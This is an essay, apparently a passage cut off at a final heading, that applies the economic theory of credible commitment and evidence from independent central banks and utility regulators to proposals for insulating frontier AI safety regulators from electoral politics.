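# Credible commitment arguments for insulating AI safety rules from electoral politics

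## The argument for putting AI safety rules beyond election politics

Insulating AI safety rules from electoral politics means giving decisions about those rules to a public body that elected politicians cannot easily direct. The idea comes from economics. From the early 1990s, many governments gave control of interest rates to independent central banks, and many put electricity and telephone companies under independent regulators, partly because the public and investors doubted that politicians would keep their promises. Some people now propose the same for AI. The campaign group ControlAI wants governments to turn their AI safety institutes, which several states set up to study advanced AI, into independent national regulators that enforce safety standards. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), a policy brief from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, considers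 whether the European Commission should hand its enforcement of the EU's AI Act to an independent agency.

The rules apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They typically require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities, publish a safety framework explaining how they will manage the risks, and report serious incidents to a public authority. They may also limit release. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, suggests that access to systems that could identify novel pathogens may need to be limited to vetted researchers.

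A government can adopt AI safety rules and later loosen them under pressure from rival states, companies or voters. Whether that calls for an independent body depends on why the government gives way, and the theory of credible commitment deals with one of the possible reasons.

### Houses on a flood plain

Economists call a policy time inconsistent when it is best to announce today but no longer best to carry out later, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with houses on a flood plain. Suppose society is better off if nobody builds there, but once houses exist, the best course is to protect them with costly dams and levees. The government announces that it will build no levees. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they can predict that the government will protect the houses once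 they are built, so they build there, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

Suppose the houses are worth 10 to their owners, a levee costs the public 15, and floods will do 20 of damage without one. Once the houses are built, society ends up at minus 5 with a levee and minus 10 without it, so a government that cares about its citizens builds the levee, even though an empty plain would have left society at zero. The owners don't pay for the levee, so they gain 10 by building if they are protected and lose 10 if they are not. They therefore build only if they expect protection, and by the time the government decides whether to build the levee, it is too late to change that expectation.

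The result does not depend on bad government. Kydland and Prescott wrote that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil". They also ruled out short-sightedness, since their policymaker considers the whole future at every step. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), which accompanied their Nobel prize, adds that the problem arises even when government and citizens want the same things.

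The mathematics shows where the loss comes from. In a simplified two-period version, people make a choice x₁ in the first period (to build or not), the government sets a policy π₂ in the second, and people then make a further choice x₂. Social welfare S depends on all three. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people choose. A government that decides in the second period takes x₁ as fixed and chooses the policy for which

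∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government that could bind itself in advance would also count the effect of the expected policy on the first choice:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The two governments choose the same policy only if the extra term is zero. That happens if people do not adjust their early choices to the policy they expect, or if their adjustments do not affect welfare. In either case the government loses nothing by deciding later, so it has no commitment problem.

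The same problem arises in many settings. Money and Banking's introductory article *Time Consistency* gives the examples of ransom payments, which free hostages but encourage more kidnapping, and taxes on factories that a company has already built, a form of what economists call hold-up. The best-known case is inflation, where a government that has promised stable prices is tempted to break its promise to create a short boom.

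### From rules to independent bodies

Kydland and Prescott proposed simple rules that are slow to change, rather than an independent agency. They suggested that Congress could pass monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. For their flood plain example, they briefly mention a simpler remedy, a law against building there. A state that can forbid the harmful response does not need people to believe its promises, although the ban must survive the same pressures. Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, follows the political scientist Giandomenico Majone in arguing that credibility matters most where governments cannot rely on coercion.

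A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because breaking it has become impossible or would harm whoever made it. Fixed rules and delegation are two ways to make such a promise. Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, apply the flood story to disaster relief instead of levees. The government vows to compensate nobody, but when a flood comes, the public sees the damage on television and demands a bailout. They argue that officials with some independence from politics could refuse aid to people who had ignored the warnings and still help the victims of a freak flood, a distinction that a rigid rule would not allow.

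Delegation means that a legislature or government gives a decision to another body. Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, use the word only for formal transfers in public law to bodies that voters do not elect and elected officials do not manage. Insulation means protecting such a body, in law and in practice, from politicians' orders, dismissals and budget cuts. Writing for the Cato Institute, Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, lists its usual features as job security for the policymakers, control over their own instruments and some say over their budget.

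Gilardi extended this reasoning from central banks to regulators. Elected politicians look to the next election, and one legislature cannot bind the next, so their promises are weak. An agency with a fixed mandate and a longer time horizon can make more credible ones. In data on 33 regulators in seven European countries, Gilardi found that the need for credibility explained a good deal of the variation in how much independence governments had granted. This is evidence about why governments delegate, but it does not show whether the agencies then kept the promises.

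One reason for caution is that a regulator's legal protection can differ from its freedom in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, compare formal independence, which is set by statute, with actual independence in practice for 16 European regulators, and find a relationship too weak to distinguish from chance. Sweden's financial regulator had strong legal protection but little practical freedom, while Germany's appeared freer in practice than on paper. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, covered seven sectors in seventeen countries and did find that formal independence matters, along with the rule of law and the number of political actors who must agree before a government can act against a regulator. Their sample is larger, and a study of 16 cases could easily miss a moderate effect. But they measure actual independence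 by how often agency heads change and how often they leave within six months of a new government taking office, so an agency head who keeps the job by giving ministers what they want would count as independent.

A regulator that is independent of politicians may still not be independent of companies. Capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. Gilardi and Maggetti therefore look at contacts and job moves between regulators and firms, as well as at regulators' links with government.

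### Commitment and expertise

Thatcher and Stone Sweet write that a government may delegate to make its promises believable, to get expertise it lacks, to make rules more quickly, or to shift the blame for unpopular decisions. In debates about AI, the argument from expertise is probably more familiar than the one from credibility. An article in Lawfare argues that insiders hold much of the relevant knowledge and that government pay and hiring rules keep specialists away. It adds that a framework designed for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4, so a regulator must be able to update its requirements without waiting for Congress.

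All of that may be right, but the commitment argument is separate. It would apply even if every minister understood frontier models as well as their developers do. The government in the flood-plain example knows exactly what levees cost and what floods destroy, yet it still cannot make people believe what it says. An advisory institute with excellent staff can therefore fully meet the need for expertise without solving the commitment problem, because a well-advised minister can still relax the rule.

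The two reasons also call for different designs. A government that delegates to get expert help can keep the power to correct the experts, and has good reason to, but one that delegates to commit itself must give up some of that power to make its promise credible. Thatcher and Stone Sweet therefore expect looser controls where politicians delegate in order to commit. However, Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of European law that gave powers to the European Commission and unexpectedly found that legal constraints were generally more associated with delegation for credibility than with delegation for efficiency. This may be because legislators want credibility but don't want to give up control.

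### The five conditions

Applied to AI, the commitment argument justifies an insulated safety body only if five things hold:

1. A later government would relax a rule that today's government wants kept, without having learned anything new.
2. Firms or other states act on the relaxation they expect, and that does harm.
3. The pressure to relax comes through elections.
4. An insulated body would face better incentives than politicians do.
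5. Politicians could not cheaply overrule, starve or dismiss it.

Each of the cases below, from central banks to American state AI laws, is a test of one or more of these conditions.

A government should be free to drop a testing requirement after learning that the tests measure nothing, and Condition 1 excludes such changes. It still covers two different situations. In one, the flood-plain case, the later government has the same aims as the earlier one. In the other, voters have chosen a government with different aims. Gilardi's 2002 article puts both under time inconsistency, together with responses to unforeseen events, which is broader than Kydland and Prescott's meaning. Gilardi (2005) treats the fear of a successor with other preferences as a separate problem, political uncertainty, and Gilardi, in *Delegation in the Regulatory State*, finds evidence of both motives across 17 European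 countries. The difference matters because a government has a better claim to bind itself against a temptation it can foresee than to bind its opponents. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) gives an American example of what appears to be a change of aims, an executive order of January 2025 that revoked the previous administration's AI safety requirements.

Condition 2, that people act on what they expect to happen to the rules, corresponds to the extra term in the equation. A developer that expects a deadline to slip might put off hiring the people who would run the tests, and a foreign government that expects its neighbour to give way might never write rules of its own. If nobody acts on the expectation, relaxing the rules later can still be a mistake, even a dangerous one, but an earlier promise not to relax them would have changed nothing beforehand.

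Elections play no part in the flood-plain example, since even a benevolent ruler for life would build the levees. Condition 3 is therefore an addition to the original theory, and a body insulated from voters and politicians is a natural remedy only if the pressure comes through them. It does in the standard account of central banking, where politicians facing re-election may favour short-term growth at the expense of later outcomes (Kovner, *Resisting the Siren Song of Easy Money*, 2026). *Independence under pressure* (2026), a speech from the French competition authority, contrasts central banks, whose independence guards against time inconsistency, with competition authorities, which must protect themselves mainly from corporate influence, whether direct or through politicians. For AI, there are at least two further sources of pressure. Bruegel starts from the threat of American trade retaliation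 against Europe, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points to competition between developers, since rivals can undercut a company that spends on safety.

Tucker complains that the literature after Kydland and Prescott mostly takes for granted that unelected officials will keep a promise that elected ones would break. Tucker's own explanation is that officials will stick to a mandate if they care more about the esteem of the public and their professional peers than about popularity, their next job or their private view of the public good. This makes condition 4 demanding, and concern about the next job exposes officials to capture. Relying on esteem also requires a goal that outsiders can check, such as an inflation target of a stated percentage. An instruction to keep banks "safe and sound" is much harder to check, and Tucker calls a vague goal "hardly commitment at all". A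 statute that told an agency only to keep AI safe would have the same weakness.

Condition 5 concerns the ways politicians can regain control of the agency. Hanretty and Koop list the main ones: appointing and removing its leaders, controlling its money, and using a legal power to override its decisions. A legislature can also take back all the power it delegated. Rangoni (2022), in *National de-delegation in multi-level settings*, studies politicians who publicly attacked regulators that they or their predecessors had created, and asks when such attacks lead to a formal reversal. Tucker thinks the legislature should keep the power to take back what it delegated, so in a democracy the protection can only make political interference harder. How hard it needs to be depends on what politicians stand to lose by leaving the agency alone. According to Money and Banking, a statutory ban on bank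 bailouts can be expected to fail for this reason, because in a crisis the alternative looks like economic collapse and legislators will pass a new law, as Congress did in 2008.

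## Central banks: the model of inflation and the evidence on independence

Economists worked out the commitment argument in most detail for inflation. A central bank can briefly raise output and employment by creating more inflation than people expected. Firms and workers agree wages in advance, so if prices rise faster than they allowed for, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more. But workers who know the central bank has a reason to surprise them will ask for higher wages beforehand, and the country then gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

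### A promise of zero inflation

*A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) models this with a policymaker who shares the public's aims, as in the flood-plain example. Income taxes and unemployment benefits lead people to work less than would be best for society, so everyone would welcome a little more employment than the market produces.

In a simple version, with output in place of the unemployment rate that Barro and Gordon use, society's loss in a given year is

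L = π² + λ(b(π − πᵉ) − k)².

π is inflation, and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they set wages. Each point of surprise inflation adds b to output, and k is the gap between the output society wants and the output the economy produces without surprises. λ is the weight society puts on output relative to inflation.

The policymaker acts after people have formed their expectations, and so takes πᵉ as fixed. The loss is smallest where

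π + λb(b(π − πᵉ) − k) = 0.

But people can work this out too. They expect the inflation that the policymaker will in fact choose, the surprise disappears, and the equation reduces to π = λbk. This is the result under discretion, meaning that the policymaker decides afresh each year. With λ = 0.5, b = 1 and k = 4, the possible outcomes are:

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Society's loss |
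|---|---|---|---|
| The policymaker promises zero inflation and keeps the promise | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| People believe the promise and the policymaker breaks it | 0 | 1.33 | 5.33 |
| People expect the policymaker to break the promise | 2 | 2 | 12 |

Keeping the promise of zero inflation still leaves a loss of 8, because output stays 4 below the level society would like. If people believed the promise, the policymaker could do better by choosing inflation of 1.33, which would raise output by the same amount, so people don't believe it. They expect inflation of 2, and the policymaker chooses 2 because holding inflation at zero would then push output down by 2 and raise the loss to 18.

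Government debt creates a second motive for surprise inflation. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, note that American public debt was around $1 trillion in 1981, so one percentage point of unexpected inflation reduced its real value by about $10 billion. That was roughly what the Federal Reserve raised in a year by creating money.

The same paper examines whether a government would keep its promise to protect its reputation. Suppose that after a broken promise people expect the discretionary rate for one year and then trust the government again. In the example, breaking the promise reduces the government's loss by 2.67 this year (8 minus 5.33) and raises it by 4 next year (12 minus 8). A government that weighs next year's losses at more than two-thirds of this year's will therefore keep its promise. Barro and Gordon's own version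 is less hopeful. In it, the gain and the later penalty are equal, so a government that discounts the future at all will break a promise of zero inflation. It can keep only a promise of some inflation, though less than under discretion, and the more it discounts the future, the more inflation the promise must allow.

The model began without elections, but they can enter it here because a government that may be out of office next year has good reason to discount next year's losses heavily. Money and Banking explains that long terms for central bankers are meant to avoid this.

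### A central banker who cares less about output

A long term of office is only part of the remedy, since a banker who shared society's preferences and made a new decision each year would still choose inflation of 2. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain by appointing a banker who puts what is, by society's standards, "too large" a weight on stable inflation. In the example, a banker who gives output a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5 chooses inflation of 1. Society's loss, measured with its own weights, falls from 12 to 9.

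By that reasoning, a banker who cared nothing about output would be better still, with inflation of zero and a loss of 8, but the reasoning leaves out economic shocks. Suppose a jump in the oil price, coming after people have set wages, would reduce output by 3 if the central bank did nothing. A banker who gives output the same weight as society does lets inflation rise 1 point above its usual level, which limits the fall in output to 2. A banker with a weight of 0.25 allows only 0.6 points of extra inflation, and output falls by 2.4. A banker who ignores output lets it fall by the full 3.

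If shocks of that size are equally likely to raise or lower output, society's average loss is 15 with a banker who gives output the same weight as society does, 12.24 with the banker whose weight is 0.25, and 12.5 with the one who ignores output. Rogoff's general result is likewise that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. Society's own weight on output is the best one for handling shocks, so a banker with a slightly lower weight handles them almost as well and meaningfully lowers average inflation. When the banker gives output almost no weight, there is hardly any average inflation left to remove, and the harm from badly handled shocks is large.

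Svensson later proposed a remedy without this cost in *Optimal Inflation Targets, `Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*. The bank gives output the same weight as society does but has a lower inflation target. In the example, a bank with a target of minus 2 would overshoot it by 2, delivering zero inflation while responding to shocks as society would wish. This works in the model, but the public would have to trust a bank that misses its target every year.

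### Independence and inflation across countries

If the theory is right, countries with more independent central banks should have lower inflation. Testing this requires a measure of independence. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) coded the central bank laws of up to 72 countries, 21 industrial and 51 developing, for each decade from the 1950s to the 1980s. They scored 16 legal features from 0 to 1, covering the governor's appointment and dismissal, the settling of disputes with the government, the bank's stated objectives, and the limits on its lending to the state. To measure independence in practice, they also counted how often governors changed and surveyed monetary specialists, receiving answers from 23 countries. The three measures had little correlation with one another.

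In the industrial countries, legal independence was associated with lower inflation. The estimates imply a difference of roughly six percentage points a year between the lowest and highest possible independence scores, though the scores of actual laws were much closer together. In the developing countries, inflation was unrelated to legal independence but higher where central bank governors changed more often. One extra change of governor every four years was associated with money losing about seven percentage points more of its value each year. Argentina, Peru and Nicaragua had above-average legal independence and some of the highest inflation in the sample.

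Neither result establishes causation. Cukierman and colleagues accept that high inflation also weakens central banks, because the public blames the bank and the bank loses authority to the finance ministry. A government may also dismiss a governor because inflation is high.

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries and found that those with politically controlled central banks tended to have higher and more variable inflation. It found little evidence that central bank independence affected the level or variability of growth or unemployment. The higher inflation fits Barro and Gordon's model, in which discretion raises inflation without adding jobs. Rogoff's model also predicts that a tough central banker will make employment less stable, but the study did not find this. With only 16 countries, the effect could have existed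 but been too small to detect.

The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* (2007) reports that in the 1970s inflation averaged 4.9% a year in Germany and 5.0% in Switzerland, whose central banks ranked as the most independent in the earliest index, compared with 12.6% in Britain and 12.5% in Italy. All four countries faced the same jumps in the oil price. In the same report's figures for 18 industrial countries, average inflation fell from 8.1% in the 1980s to 3.2% in the 1990s, as independence spread. However, it fell in all 18, including Germany and Switzerland, where central banks were already independent, so the spread of independence cannot be the whole explanation.

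When Cukierman and colleagues separated the components of their index, the limits on lending to the government accounted for the whole result in the industrial countries. The provisions on the governor, on who makes policy and on the bank's objectives added nothing significant. The Congressional Research Service points this out and complains that researchers tend to neglect how little effect the measures of isolation from politics have.

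Tucker (2016), in *How Can Central Banks Deliver Credible Commitment and Be “Emergency Institutions”?*, regards the government's need for money as a more basic reason for central bank independence than the temptation to create a boom. A government that controls the printing press can pay its bills without asking parliament for taxes, so Tucker would forbid a central bank to lend to the government on the government's orders. This is awkward for anyone who wants to copy the model elsewhere, because such a ban is closer to one of Kydland and Prescott's fixed rules than to insulation, and it deals with the need for money more directly than with the temptation to create a boom.

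Laws are also a poor guide to the day-to-day pressure on central banks. Binder (2018), using a narrative approach, found that politicians put pressure on about one central bank in ten on average. Inflation tended to be higher, and to last longer, where they did. Kovner, who directs research at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, points out that the Federal Reserve's independence in practice developed over decades after Congress settled its legal form in 1935, notably through a 1951 agreement with the Treasury. That independence can still be challenged, as in *Trump v. Cook*, the litigation over the President's attempt to remove a Federal Reserve governor.

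Economists still disagree about how to interpret this evidence. Kovner concludes that greater independence, both legal and operational, brings lower and steadier inflation on average. The Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* argues that legal independence predicts results poorly and that price stability depends more on how much a society values it. The second view seems right about statutes alone, given how differently they performed in rich and poor countries. It is less persuasive about independence in practice, which statutes measure badly.

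Independence might also help for reasons unrelated to commitment. Romer and Romer (1997), in *Institutions for Monetary Stability*, observe that earlier designs for central banks all rest on the assumption that time inconsistency is the central problem. They want monetary policy to be set by specialists who can quickly adopt advances in economics, under a board of trustees whom politicians choose. If the inflation of the 1970s came partly from mistakes about how the economy worked, then some of the benefit attributed to commitment comes from expertise.

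### Whether delegation only moves the problem

Cukierman and colleagues begin their article with a children's story. Frog and Toad want to stop eating cookies, so Frog puts them in a box, ties string around it and places it on a high shelf. Toad remarks that they can still reach the box by climbing a ladder.

McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, uses this to object to delegation. If the government cannot bind itself to low inflation, it cannot bind itself to leave the central bank alone either. Contracts between governments and central banks therefore "merely relocate" the problem. McCallum also doubts that the problem is as general as the theory implies, because a central bank can respond to recessions while keeping average inflation low, even if nothing forces it to.

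Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, put the first objection into a model. Rotondi (2000), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, sets out its steps. The government announces a penalty that the central banker will suffer for inflation, and people then set wages. Next, the government may change the penalty, at a cost to itself that grows with the size of the change. Finally, the banker chooses inflation. If φ is the weight of that cost in the government's calculations, inflation comes out at

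π = λbk / (1 + φ(1 + λb²)²).

With the numbers used above, inflation is 2 if the government loses nothing by changing the penalty, the same as if it had never delegated. With φ = 1, inflation falls to about 0.6. It reaches zero only if φ is infinite, in which case the government cares only about not changing the penalty.

When the game repeats year after year, Jensen finds that making delegation harder to undo also makes perfect behaviour harder to sustain. Without delegation, the government keeps its promise if it values next year's losses at two-thirds of this year's or more. With φ = 1, the threshold rises to about 87%. Delegation lowers the inflation that follows a loss of reputation from 2 to 0.6, so the government has less reason to protect its reputation.

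Rotondi summarises several replies from economists who defend delegation. Alesina argues that dismissing a tough central banker is harder than going back on an announcement. That is plausible, but it assumes the cost that Jensen wanted to explain. Persson and Tabellini give a better answer, which is that the cost of changing the institution needs to be high only until existing wage contracts expire. If wage contracts last a year and a new central bank law takes two, people will adjust their wages before the law changes, and the government will surprise nobody. Other economists reach a similar result by assuming that the public can see the terms of the delegation, but Jensen responds that this assumption simply rules out secret changes. Rotondi adds that a central banker with a personal reputation for low inflation can make the arrangement credible without prohibitive costs.

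So McCallum and Jensen are right that delegation does nothing unless the government loses something by undoing it, and politics determines the size of that loss, which their models take as given. But delegation can still help. In Jensen's own model, a moderate loss removes more than two-thirds of the inflation in a single round, and Persson and Tabellini's reply suggests that a delay can be enough if it outlasts the decisions people make in reliance on the promise. Some countries let the government overrule the central bank openly under a procedure set in advance, an arrangement that Lohmann (1992) modelled.

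### The support for low inflation

If governments must be deterred from undoing central bank independence, someone has to deter them. Posen (1995) argues in *Declarations Are Not Enough* that the financial sector mainly does this. Low inflation benefits some groups and hurts others, and granting independence does not settle the conflict between them. Without a group to defend it when fighting inflation becomes painful, the central bank will give way or lose its independence. On this view, countries with independent central banks have low inflation because the financial sector's opposition to inflation produces both.

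Posen tested this on 17 rich countries between 1950 and 1989, using decade averages. No one can observe the strength of the financial lobby directly, so he built an index from four features of each country. A country scored higher if its banks could also deal in securities or insurance, which gives financial firms a common interest, and if an agency other than the central bank supervised them, which removes a source of quarrels. It also scored higher if it was a federal state and if its parliament had fewer parties, since Posen expected a nationally organised lobby to have more influence in such systems.

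The index predicted both legal independence and inflation. Inflation was about 1.3 percentage points a year lower where financial opposition was one standard deviation stronger, a typical difference between countries. Once Posen controlled for financial opposition, legal independence had no significant relation to inflation. The relationship between financial opposition and inflation also held, though less strongly, in a wider sample of 32 countries with low or moderate inflation.

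The index of financial opposition is the weak point, because federalism and party systems could affect inflation for reasons unrelated to banks. A federal constitution, for example, may make it harder for a government to change any law, including the central bank's. The 68 observations come from only 17 countries, and these features rarely change, so the data contain much less information than 68 independent observations would. If the legal index is also a poor measure of actual independence, some of the effect of independence could be wrongly attributed to financial opposition. Rotondi notes that Alesina disputed Posen's findings.

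Posen raises another difficulty that does not depend on the index. If independence works by making promises credible, an independent central bank should bring inflation down with little unemployment, because people will lower their wage demands as soon as it announces its intention. Several studies that Posen cites found that disinflation caused at least as much unemployment in countries with independent central banks as elsewhere, and apparently more. This suggests that the banks reduced inflation by being willing to cause recessions and politically able to survive them, at least as much as by being believed. The finding is serious for the commitment argument because Rogoff's banker is supposed to change what people expect.

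Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, are sceptical of both explanations. They compared average inflation in 62 countries from 1973 to 1994, controlling for more factors than earlier studies had. With these controls, central bank independence played almost no role, and the financial sector's opposition to inflation explained little. Inflation was lower in countries that traded more and had stable politics, and higher where governments had large spending needs or trouble collecting ordinary taxes.

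Their result is weaker evidence against independence than it looks. They used the legal index of Cukierman and colleagues, and 44 of their 62 countries were outside the high-income group, where that index had already failed to predict inflation. They also controlled for a country's earlier inflation, which could hide part of the effect of long-standing independence. But they show that the simple correlation in rich countries does not hold generally, and that openness to trade and the state of the public finances can matter more than legal independence.

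### Why central banking was a favourable case

Tucker would allow delegation to an independent agency only if society has settled preferences, the goal is reasonably clear, delegation would substantially ease a commitment problem, and the agency would not have to make major choices about who gains and who loses. Monetary policy comes unusually close to meeting all four conditions, although Posen would dispute that it meets the last.

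Money and Banking describes how central banks announce a single number as their target for inflation, report regularly on their progress and explain each decision by its effect on the target. Inflation statistics come out every month, so a bank cannot hide a drift from its mandate for long. Surveys of the inflation people expect also make credibility itself observable. In the 1970s, expected inflation in the United States jumped when oil prices did. From 1990 it hardly moved with them, and actual inflation averaged 2.0% a year up to 2018, compared with 5.2% between 1965 and 1989. The Federal Reserve announced a numerical target only in 2012, so for most of that time people had to judge it by its record.

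The financial sector knew how to read these figures and had reason to complain about them. Posen describes how it watches the central bank through public statements and personal contacts, employs former central bank officials and supplies some of the candidates for governor. In most industries those would be signs of capture. Lohmann even reads Rogoff's proposal as perhaps "deliberately allowing the central banker to be captured by the financial community". These ties did little harm to the inflation target because the bankers wanted what the mandate required. Such ties are riskier for most regulators, and would be for an AI safety body, because the companies with the closest contacts bear the cost of strict rules.

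Posen argues that where high inflation has lasted for years, as in Brazil, banks have adapted their business to it and are likely to support continued high inflation. An independent central bank in such a country therefore lacks the support of the banks, which are usually its main defenders.

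## Utility regulators: protecting investors from later governments

In the 1980s and 1990s, governments that sold their electricity and telephone companies needed private owners to spend large sums on equipment that would take decades to pay for itself. Those owners had to consider how later governments might change their prices.

### A power station that cannot leave

Suppose a power station costs 100 to build and 20 to run over its lifetime, and its electricity is worth 180 to customers. The government promises to let the company charge 130 in total. At that price, the company makes a profit of 10 and customers are 50 better off.

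After the company has spent the 100 to build the station, the government cuts the total price to 20 shortly before an election. The company loses its 100 but keeps the station running, because closing it would not bring the money back. Customers are 160 better off instead of 50. This is called hold-up, and a company that expects it will not build the station.

| Situation | Company's gain | Customers' gain |
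|---|---|---|
| The company builds and the government keeps its promise | 10 | 50 |
| The company builds and the government cuts the price | −100 | 160 |
| The company expects the cut and does not build | 0 | 0 |

The danger depends on how much of the investment the company could recover by leaving. If it could sell the station abroad for 70, the government could not push the price below 90, because below that the company would do better to sell. Spiller (1992) uses this point in *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization* to explain why developing countries had privatised many industrial companies but few utilities. Most factories have equipment with other uses or sell their goods abroad, whereas a telephone network has one use and its customers are also voters.

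Even a small risk of the cut can stop the investment. In the example, a one-in-ten chance turns an expected profit of 10 into an expected loss of 1. The company might still build if it could charge more. If it puts the chance at one in four, it needs a price of about 153 to break even, compared with 120 if it trusted the government. But a higher price makes the cut more tempting, since customers would save 133 instead of 110. *Regulatory Effectiveness* (Cubbin and Stern, 2004) describes how investors demanded high returns and early repayment for this reason, and how such contracts collapsed in Asia after 1997 and in Argentina from 2000.

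Hold-up differs from the flood-plain case because cutting the price mainly moves money from shareholders to customers, whereas building the levee makes society as a whole better off once the houses are there. A government will cut the price only if it cares more about customers than shareholders, perhaps because the customers vote and many of the shareholders are foreign. Elections therefore matter more here, though Cubbin and Stern note that authoritarian governments facing serious protests have the same incentive.

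### What restrained governments in five countries

Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They looked for three safeguards: limits on the regulator's discretion, limits on changing the regulatory system, and courts or other institutions that enforce both. They found that very different procedures could work as long as something restrained arbitrary government action. Without that restraint, companies would not make long-term investments, and public ownership might be the only feasible choice.

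British governments had difficulty making credible promises to investors. The party in power usually controls Parliament, so it can undo a court ruling with a new law, and no written constitution protects investors. Yet investment in telecommunications jumped after the government sold British Telecom. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector*, attribute this partly to the company's licence, which set out how the regulator would control its prices. British courts seldom overruled regulators, but they had a long tradition of upholding contracts, and the licence worked much like one. Changing it against the company's wishes involved several public agencies. The custom of publishing a white paper before a major policy change also slowed governments down.

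That evidence is incomplete because the Conservatives won every election in the period, so no government that disliked privatisation had yet tested the licence. Spiller and Vogelsang accept that this continuity may explain part of the investors' confidence.

Jamaica relied on a much more rigid promise. In 1988 it gave its telephone company, which the British firm Cable & Wireless soon controlled, 25-year licences with an option to renew for 25 more. *Embedding Regulatory Autonomy* (Stirton and Lodge, 2002) reports that the licences guaranteed an after-tax return of 17.5 to 20% on shareholders' capital, and that a minister adjusted prices every year to deliver it. *Regulation, institutions and commitment* (Spiller and Sampson, 1993) reports much better service than before. Spiller and Sampson thought the arrangement looked inefficient in the abstract but was a pragmatic answer to the difficulty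 Jamaican governments had in making promises to utilities.

Spiller had warned that the high return and long monopoly might tempt a later government to renegotiate. By the late 1990s Jamaicans could make international calls over the internet without paying Cable & Wireless, and the government wanted to develop an information technology industry. In 1998 it licensed five satellite operators. When Cable & Wireless went to court, the Attorney General argued that granting the original licences had been unconstitutional. Stirton and Lodge think these moves were arguably part of a concerted effort to force the company to renegotiate. The government negotiated an end to the monopoly long before the licences were due to expire in 2013.

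It is hard to say whether Jamaica broke its promise or adapted to a technology that nobody had foreseen in 1988. Either way, the licences had held for about ten years, and the high returns in that period helped pay for expanding the domestic network. This fits Persson and Tabellini's argument about wage contracts that a promise has to last only as long as the decisions people base on it.

Jamaica also set up an independent regulator, which began work in 1997. Its statute gave it authority over "approved organisations", but no law named any, so until 2000 it could only advise the minister. A levy on the same organisations was supposed to fund it, but Cable & Wireless declined to pay.

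Spiller's own comparison included Argentina and Chile, which prepared for privatization very differently. Argentina sold its telephone network while leaving the government wide discretion, and only three outside investors wanted to take it over. Chile passed a detailed electricity law that limited regulators' discretion, and applied it to the state-owned companies before selling them so that investors could see how it worked. At the time of the study, Chile's private generating companies were investing $2 billion. Because the countries differed in many other ways and sold companies in different industries, the contrast only illustrates the theory and can't be treated as a test of it.

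Spiller recommended limiting a regulator's discretion as well as making it independent. An agency that ministers cannot control may bankrupt a company even when the government does not want it to, and one with a vague mandate gives investors little protection.

### Do independent regulators bring more investment?

Cubbin and Stern tested the theory on electricity in 28 developing countries between 1980 and 2001. They gave a country one point for each of four features: a law on electricity regulation, a regulator separate from the ministry, funding from licence fees, and freedom to pay staff outside civil service scales. They compared each country with itself over time, allowed for changes in income, and found that each extra point was associated with 4.3% more generating capacity per person. Across their main models, a country with all four features had roughly 15 to 25% more capacity than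 it would have had with none.

The effect grew as regulators gained experience. Countries whose regulator was more than three years old had about 25 to 35% more generation capacity, other things being equal. The published version, Cubbin and Stern (2006), *The Impact of Regulatory Governance and Privatization on Electricity Industry Generation Capacity*, reports that the benefit increased for more than ten years and that the results held after allowing for possible reverse causation. The theory predicts a slow increase, since investors learn whether to trust a regulator by watching it.

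However, the figures provide little evidence about independence itself. In the 2004 version, Cubbin and Stern looked at the four features one at a time. An electricity law was associated with about 18% more capacity, and a separate regulator with about 10%. Freedom from civil service pay scales was associated with less capacity, the opposite of what they expected. Countries tended to adopt the law and the regulator together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The estimates for older regulators also include ministries that regulated under a law. Much of the benefit may therefore come from written rules, just as the limits on lending to the government accounted for the results on central bank laws.

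In nine Latin American countries between 1980 and 1998, the same index had no detectable effect on private investment in power generation, even though private investors are the people the promise is meant to reassure. With only 99 observations, the test could have missed a real effect. But *Electricity sector reform in developing countries* also found no obvious gains from privatisation or regulation on their own in 36 developing and transitional countries from 1985 to 2003.

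Jamison is more confident in *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* (2026), citing decades of evidence that limits on government opportunism bring more investment and better service. That claim is easier to defend than one about independent agencies specifically, because the limits can take other forms. Jamison suggests that if American presidents gain more control over regulators, Congress could compensate with clearer statutes and with rules fixed for a set period.

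### Spain's solar subsidies

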